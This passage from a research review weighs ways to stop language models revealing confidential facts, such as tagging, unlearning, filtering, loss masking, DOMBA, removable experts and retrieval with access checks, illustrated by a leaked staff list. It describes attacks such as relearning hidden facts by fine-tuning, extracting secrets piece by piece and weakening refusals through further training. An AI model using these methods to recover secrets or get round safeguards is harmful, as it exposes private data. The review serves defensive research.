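The lengths of the matches support much of this criticism. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, so long passages made up about 3% of the text on average. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction.

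An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B measured how much of a book the model's output covered at three stages of training. The base model covered up to 92.0%. The chat version covered 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages have the same weakness as the earlier ones, but the base model also produced a 2,680-word passage, so it had clearly memorized some of the text. Chat training made that text much harder to extract but didn't remove it.

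We can't infer from these results, or from the earlier extraction of books, how easily someone could recover Okafor's line. Coverage tended to be higher for popular books. The researchers also wrote their prompts from the books themselves, but someone looking for a secret can't summarize a document they have never seen.

### Does unlearning remove facts or hide them?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget chosen content. A model that answers wrongly afterwards may have lost the fact or may only have stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the same measure of information that describes how much a tag can help. If Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the method has removed the fact only if

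I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, somebody who examined the new weights would learn nothing about the answer.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it by fine-tuning. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that couldn't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and asked about the remaining fifth. The retraining could not teach the model the missing answers, so if they came back, unlearning had only hidden them. The recovery rate is

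accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, all three unlearning methods had recovery rates of at least 88%, so most of the knowledge had survived. These rates slightly overstate how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and a guess is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original advantage over guessing.

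Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. The researchers taught a model random birth years for invented people, and two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Many of the experiments on access rights and secret keys also used facts from fine-tuning. If such facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones, those experiments may make protection look more durable than it would be for a staff list learned in pretraining.

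Deeb and Roger ran a further test that closely resembles what a confidentiality tag would have to do. They trained a model to withhold some people's birth years while still giving other people's. To make sure the facts stayed in the weights, they taught the facts to the first half of the model's layers and the withholding to the second half. Accuracy on the hidden facts was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on some of them. Someone who knew part of Norland's staff list might similarly recover the rest by retraining the model on the part they knew.

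*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning can restore forgotten content even when the new data doesn't overlap with it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) observed the same effect in a much simpler setting, where researchers could trace how fine-tuning on unrelated logical clauses reversed the erasure.

Newer unlearning methods resist the recovery of forgotten knowledge better, but the results are mixed. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed recovery compared with common alternatives, though not as much as retraining without the data. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduced how much knowledge came back. In *BLADE* (2026), two recent methods became less effective after researchers retrained the model on the forgotten data. This is weaker evidence that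 the knowledge was only hidden, since the retraining could have taught the model the facts again.

### When the developer keeps training

After fine-tuning a model on conversations, developers often add preference training, which uses the same kind of loss function as SudoLM to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. This can unintentionally weaken an earlier restriction. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the rate at which a model with 1 billion weights refused harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points after preference training on general conversations.

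The researchers also tested whether the last part of pretraining affected this loss. They made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, equal to about 1% of its earlier training data. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The web and safety copies refused about equally often after fine-tuning, but preference training lowered the safety copy's refusal rate by 24.0 points, compared with 32.2 for the web copy. The other kinds of text reduced the drop little or not at all.

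A standard test before preference training would not have shown this difference. The benefit appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly vanished when that final stretch was a few hundredths of a percent the size of earlier training. The safety copy still lost a large share of its refusals.

If confidentiality tags behaved the same way, the MeCo recipe would use them at the wrong stage, because it removes tags for the last tenth of pretraining. A developer might need to keep some tagged documents in the data until the end. But the comparison may not hold, because the protective text in Lu and colleagues' experiment showed how to handle harmful requests, whereas a tag on a staff list only labels it.

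### Do restrictions last longer if they start in pretraining?

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that adding comments based on a set of values early in pretraining helped with some behaviors but not others. A language model wrote these short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, following a written set of values. A special token, masked in the loss, marked the start of each comment. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only near the end, and a third on them at both times. All three then had the same post-training on conversations.

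In models with 3 billion weights, adding comments from the start of training made the models follow the written values better and make fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding comments only near the end did not improve the dilemma results. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points on these dilemmas in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one. But adding comments only near the end worked at least as well for resisting prompts designed to bypass refusals.

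This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that recent training matters for refusals. Confidentiality may depend on both kinds of behavior, since a model has to judge whether a fact is private and then withhold it under pressure. The benefits in Minder and colleagues' experiments also shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the values from pretraining. An early intervention may therefore need later training that supports it, and someone who fine-tunes a model to recover secrets would be training against it.

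In the Safety Pretraining experiments described earlier, measures applied during pretraining also continued to reduce harmful compliance after fine-tuning on mathematics. That fine-tuning was harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the measures would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

Source tags can also continue to work after some later training. Gao and colleagues' MeCo model still did slightly better on benchmarks when given a suitable web address after its cooldown on 16 billion untagged tokens. This is weak evidence about confidentiality. The cooldown used similar web text, and nothing in it rewarded the model for ignoring a tag. Its low learning rate also limited how much the weights changed. Most importantly, the test measured whether supplying a tag still improved the model's answers, while a confidentiality tag would have to prevent an answer when the user supplies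 no tag.

A direct test could combine Deeb and Roger's method with the invented companies described earlier. Once a model had learned to respect the tags, researchers would fine-tune it on the secrets of some companies. If it began to reveal the secrets of the others, the restriction would have failed. Researchers could repeat the test with harmless fine-tuning and with preference training to cover all three ways a restriction might weaken.

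### What can a fine-tuning service prevent?

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect their data and test the result before anyone uses it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose a way to find training examples that would weaken safety even if they look harmless. They first define a safety score S for the start of the model's reply to a harmful request:

S = logit of "I" − logit of "Sure"

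Refusals often begin with "I", and compliant replies with "Sure". If training on an example changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, then S changes by about

−η (g · ∇S)

Here ∇S is the direction of weight change that raises S fastest. A large positive g · ∇S therefore predicts that the example will make refusals less likely.

The service first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, the service removes the examples with the highest values and trains again. The service rejects the request if no version is both safe and useful. In the experiments, harmful compliance stayed below 6%.

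This procedure depends on a safety test that catches the problem. Hu and colleagues assume a reliable test and exclude hidden triggers and coded data that could evade it. That assumption is doubtful for confidentiality. The models in Goel and colleagues' experiments kept nearly the same safety scores while their privacy judgment got much worse, so a service that tested only safety might approve them immediately. The service would need a separate disclosure test, preferably one that uses planted secrets and scores the model on whether it reveals them.

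A service can also limit the training itself, for example by offering only LoRA, though Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this protects less as customers use more data. *RefusalGuard* restricts how fine-tuning can change the model and preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA. A service could also train the model on safety examples after the customer's training, since a few of them restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

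None of these measures protects a model whose weights anyone can download. A person who has the weights can train on any data, skip the tests and leave out the repair step. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defense meant to make the weights themselves resist fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. For released weights, leaving confidential documents out of the training data is therefore likely to be more durable than teaching the model to withhold them.

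## When is it better to remove, separate or guard the data?

If nobody should learn a fact from a model, leaving it out of training is safer than tagging it. If only some users are allowed to see the fact, a developer can put it in a removable part of the model or in a database with access controls. Tags make the most sense when the model has to use a fact without stating it, or when removing the fact would also remove too much useful text. Researchers have not compared tagging with these alternatives on the same secrets, and many of the existing experiments removed whole subjects, such as biology, instead of individual facts.

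| Approach | What the model still knows | Labels needed | What an attacker who retrains the model may recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality tag | Everything | Every secret | Probably the secret | Leaks and wrongful refusals |
| Removing documents | Nothing from them | Every copy | Secrets in missed copies | Loss of useful text |
| Masking secrets | The text around them | The exact words of each secret | Missed copies, and hints in the surrounding text | Loss of detail |
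| Removable module | The secret, while the module is on | The right module for each document | Little, if the attacker doesn't have the module | Harder training or slower answers |
| Database with access checks | Only what the software looks up | Access rights for each document | Nothing, if training also left the documents out | A search for each question |

### Removing text before training

Filtering can keep knowledge out of a model even when attackers try to train it back in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing biology text that could help someone make weapons. Software first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored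 the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The resulting models, which had 6.9 billion weights, scored no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to rate each answer separately. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

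Removing a random secret from the training data should protect it even better than removal protects knowledge of biology. An attacker can collect biology papers and train a model on them, but nobody can teach a model that Okafor's phone number is 555-0142 without already knowing it. Finding every copy of the secret is difficult, though, because a leaked staff list has no special vocabulary to search for.

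Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens in them. To remove tokens, they replaced each one with a placeholder, which they left out of the loss. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with tokens removed scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects.

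The slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical text on average, so a model could do badly on it and still have memorized one phone number from a passage the filter missed.

Removal also limits what a developer can teach the model later. After refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. But simple classifiers that Rathi and Radford trained on the filtered models' activations struggled to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. So a filtered model can learn to refuse questions about a whole subject, but it may be hard to teach it finer distinctions within that subject.

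### Keeping the document but not the secret

Confidentially Redacted Training is the two-labeler method of Zhao and colleagues described earlier. Before the labelers run, software replaces every copy of a sentence after the first with a mask. Training then alternates between ordinary updates on the sentences without masks or flags and differentially private updates on the rest.

Under the guarantee, if a model trains on a secret instead of a mask, the probability of any outcome is at most e^ε times what it would have been, plus a small allowance δ. The guarantee holds only if the more cautious labeler catches every secret that the first one misses. If both miss 1% of secrets, the δ in the average guarantee grows by 0.01, because nothing protects those secrets. A developer without a good enough labeler can train privately on every sentence, but the added noise usually makes the model worse.

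Copies also weaken the guarantee, and the software in the experiments removed only exact duplicates. If five differently worded sentences reveal the same secret and the first labeler misses them all, their ε values add up. With ε = 1 for each, the factor rises from e (about 2.7) to e⁵ (about 148).

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on small sets of customer-service dialogues. They inserted random six-digit numbers into the dialogues, each number 20 times. A GPT-2 model trained this way showed almost no sign of memorizing the numbers and predicted ordinary text nearly as well as a model without protection. When they used masking alone, memorization rose sharply as the labeler missed more secrets.

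A simpler method is to mask the loss on the secret itself. Kosireddy and Lucas tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (2025). They added an invented email signature to 100 Enron emails and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights. Given a sign-off and the invented name, the model completed the signature in all 100 attempts after ordinary training, and in none when the signature had been masked. The model trained without masking also wrote the whole signature 47% of the time when the prompt was just a single space.

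That test counted only exact copies and included no attempts to recover the signature by fine-tuning. A masked secret can also influence what the model learns from the words after it. If the staff list continues "Ask for Okafor on the depot line", that sentence teaches the model the link unless somebody masks it too. Restoring medical knowledge to Rathi and Radford's largest models took about four times as much fine-tuning when they had replaced the medical tokens as when they had only masked the loss.

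A developer who can't find the secrets in the training data can still make a model less likely to memorize them. *Hubble* inserted invented biographies, book passages and other texts into pretraining data up to 256 times each. Models with 8 billion weights memorized these texts less when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. At the end of training, models with 1 billion weights showed no measurable memory of texts that had appeared only in the first quarter. In these models, texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout training.

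*Hubble* suggests putting secrets early in pretraining, but Lu and colleagues' results suggested that a restriction may last longer if the text that teaches it comes late. A developer could try placing real secrets early and using invented tagged examples to teach the restriction late.

Dilution and early placement don't guarantee that a particular secret is protected. Larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions, and personal details could still be recovered when the training data contained paraphrases instead of exact copies. With 16 copies of a biography, attackers who already knew most of a person's details could identify a missing one almost every time, but those who knew only the name succeeded much less often.

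### Combining two models that know different secrets

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) lets an organization train on confidential documents without exposing the contents to every user. It divides the documents between two models so that no secret appears in both halves. It then combines the models' predictions when generating an answer, so that a token is likely only if both models give it a high probability.

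Taking the lower of the two probabilities would not be enough, because a model that knows a secret also gives every alternative a very low probability. DOMBA therefore divides each probability by that model's geometric mean over all tokens:

rᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) / Gᵢ

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that model i gives to token t, and Gᵢ is the geometric mean. The strictest version makes each token's final probability proportional to the lower of r₁(t) and r₂(t).

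Suppose that the next token must be one of 100 surnames. A model that has never seen Norland's staff list gives each surname 1%. A model that has seen it gives "Okafor" 97% and divides the remaining 3% equally among the others. The results, rescaled to add up to 100%, are:

| Method of combining the models | Probability of "Okafor" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 49% |
| Lower of the two probabilities | 25% |
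| Lower of the two relative probabilities (DOMBA) | 1.1% |

For authorized users, the software switches to a version in which both models were trained on the documents those users may read. The two models together can then output the secrets in those documents.

Segal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 117 million weights on recipes and film reviews, treating each kind of dish or each film as a separate access level. Lower perplexity is better. The attack score is the probability that an attacker ranks a real secret, such as a cast member's name, above a decoy. Random guessing would score 0.5.

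| Model | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Separate model for each access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not needed | Not needed |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA kept most of the benefit of training on everything, while separate models had too little data. DOMBA still leaked slightly, and it runs two models for each answer. It also depends on dividing the documents correctly. If Norland's personnel and dispatch offices both have the staff list, their documents must go into the same half. Public documents would need to go into both halves, or combining the models would suppress facts that anyone is allowed to know. The leaked list would be harder to handle in a web corpus, where copies could end up in both halves.

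### Putting knowledge in removable parts

A model can also store knowledge from different documents in separate parts that an operator can switch on or off. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues had each data owner train a module, called an expert, alongside a frozen public model. The owner shares the trained expert but not the data. Training an expert changes no other weights, so removing it removes everything the model learned from that owner's data.

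Adding seven experts raised the average score on a broad set of benchmarks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Norland could similarly train an expert on its internal files and switch it on only for employees. That would not protect Okafor's line in the staff list from employees who shouldn't see it, unless the list had its own expert.

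An active expert can also leak the text it learned from. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from the combined model and 1.6% from a model trained on the public data and then on mathematics alone. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had seen none of the documents, so some matches were guesses. They recommend adding differential privacy for sensitive data.

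Companies can use smaller modules, called adapters, for the same purpose. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains one adapter for each subject on top of a frozen model, and the software loads or merges adapters according to a policy based on the user's role. Adapters may be too small to hold everything a model learns from a large corpus.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the modules into pretraining. Labels on the data determine which module each batch of text uses and updates. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four restricted subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. After one training run, they could switch on any combination of modules, and the model nearly matched separate models trained on filtered data. The gap in ability between having and lacking a restricted subject widened as they increased the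 model's size to 5 billion weights.

This method gives a weaker guarantee than *FlexOlmo* because the modules share more of what they learn. In the 800-million-weight model, about half of the batches from restricted subjects also updated the shared weights. This sharing helps the model learn, but it means Okafor's number could remain after an operator switches the module off. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text on each subject but did not test whether it had kept particular facts. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect larger attacks to recover some knowledge.

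Confining restricted knowledge to a removable part of the model may tolerate missing labels better than filtering does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let text labeled as restricted update only a dedicated part of the model, which they erased after training. Unlabeled text could update the whole model, but unlabeled text on the restricted subject still mostly changed the dedicated part. When they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after an unlearning method. The model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly.

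That tolerance probably depends on the restricted texts resembling each other. An unlabeled biology article is similar to labeled ones, so the same part of the model can process it, but Okafor's line looks like a public contact page, so training on an unlabeled copy may well update the shared weights.

### Guarding the answer or the document

A developer can leave a secret in the model and check each answer against an index of restricted text. This needs no retraining, and the developer can update the index at any time. But an index of exact matches misses paraphrases, and a caller could ask for Okafor's number one digit at a time. Blocking 555-0142 in every form would also stop the model from giving out the depot's public number. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the check.

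Keeping the document out of the weights avoids these problems. When a supervisor asks who answers the depot line at night, software checks the supervisor's access rights, searches only the files those rights cover and puts the relevant passage in the prompt. When an outside caller asks, the search returns nothing about Okafor, so the model has nothing to reveal. Norland can change a person's access immediately, without retraining the model.

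This also works with models that have never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. That is a weakness if anyone can supply the passage, but useful if the operator controls the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge.

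Some researchers are trying to move facts out of the weights during pretraining. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues train a model to look up certain facts in a database. They leave the retrieved values out of the loss, so training does less to make the model memorize them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the idea to passages of text that don't fit a fixed database format. The main aim was to let people inspect and edit the model's knowledge, but an operator could add access checks to such a database.

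Retrieval also has limits. Segal and colleagues point out that it may not teach a model an organization's writing style or specialist vocabulary, and suggest combining it with training. Retrieval also protects only the copy in the database. If the leaked staff list is still in the pretraining text, the model may answer from memory, so the developer has to remove that copy too.

### When would a tag still be useful?

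The best argument for tags is that some knowledge is useful even when a model shouldn't repeat it. Norland might want an assistant to plan deliveries around Okafor's shifts without telling customers who works at night. A model trained with the staff list filtered out couldn't plan around those shifts. A model with an expert for the staff list could, but the expert alone wouldn't stop it from naming Okafor. The model would also need a way to distinguish facts it may state from facts it may only use, which tags could in principle provide.

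Tagging also wastes less text than filtering when labels are wrong. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the targeted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets. Filtering with this classifier would discard more harmless documents than dangerous ones. If a developer tagged the flagged documents instead, the model could still learn from all of them, though it might later refuse to share some harmless facts.

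A developer can often get the same benefits without relying on the model to withhold confidential information. To plan deliveries, the assistant could query a scheduling program about whether the depot has cover at 2 a.m. and receive only "yes" or "no". If the task requires Okafor's name, software can put it in the prompt for that task alone. The model might still reveal the name, but only in that conversation, whereas a name in the weights could be revealed in any conversation. For documents that are useful mainly for their language, a developer can mask the names and numbers and train on the rest.

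Access checks and separate experts also give guarantees that tags can't. If Okafor's line is in neither the weights nor the prompt, no wording of a question can extract it, though a caller might still infer it from other facts. Both approaches depend on correct labels, so a missed copy of the staff list would defeat either. But tags also depend on the model learning the right response to them and keeping it through adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning.

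For Norland, it would be safer to leave the leaked list out of pretraining, keep the contact page in, and store the real staff list in a database that supervisors can search. Tags would then be used only where a model needs broad knowledge from confidential documents, database queries cannot replace that knowledge, and an occasional leak would be tolerable.
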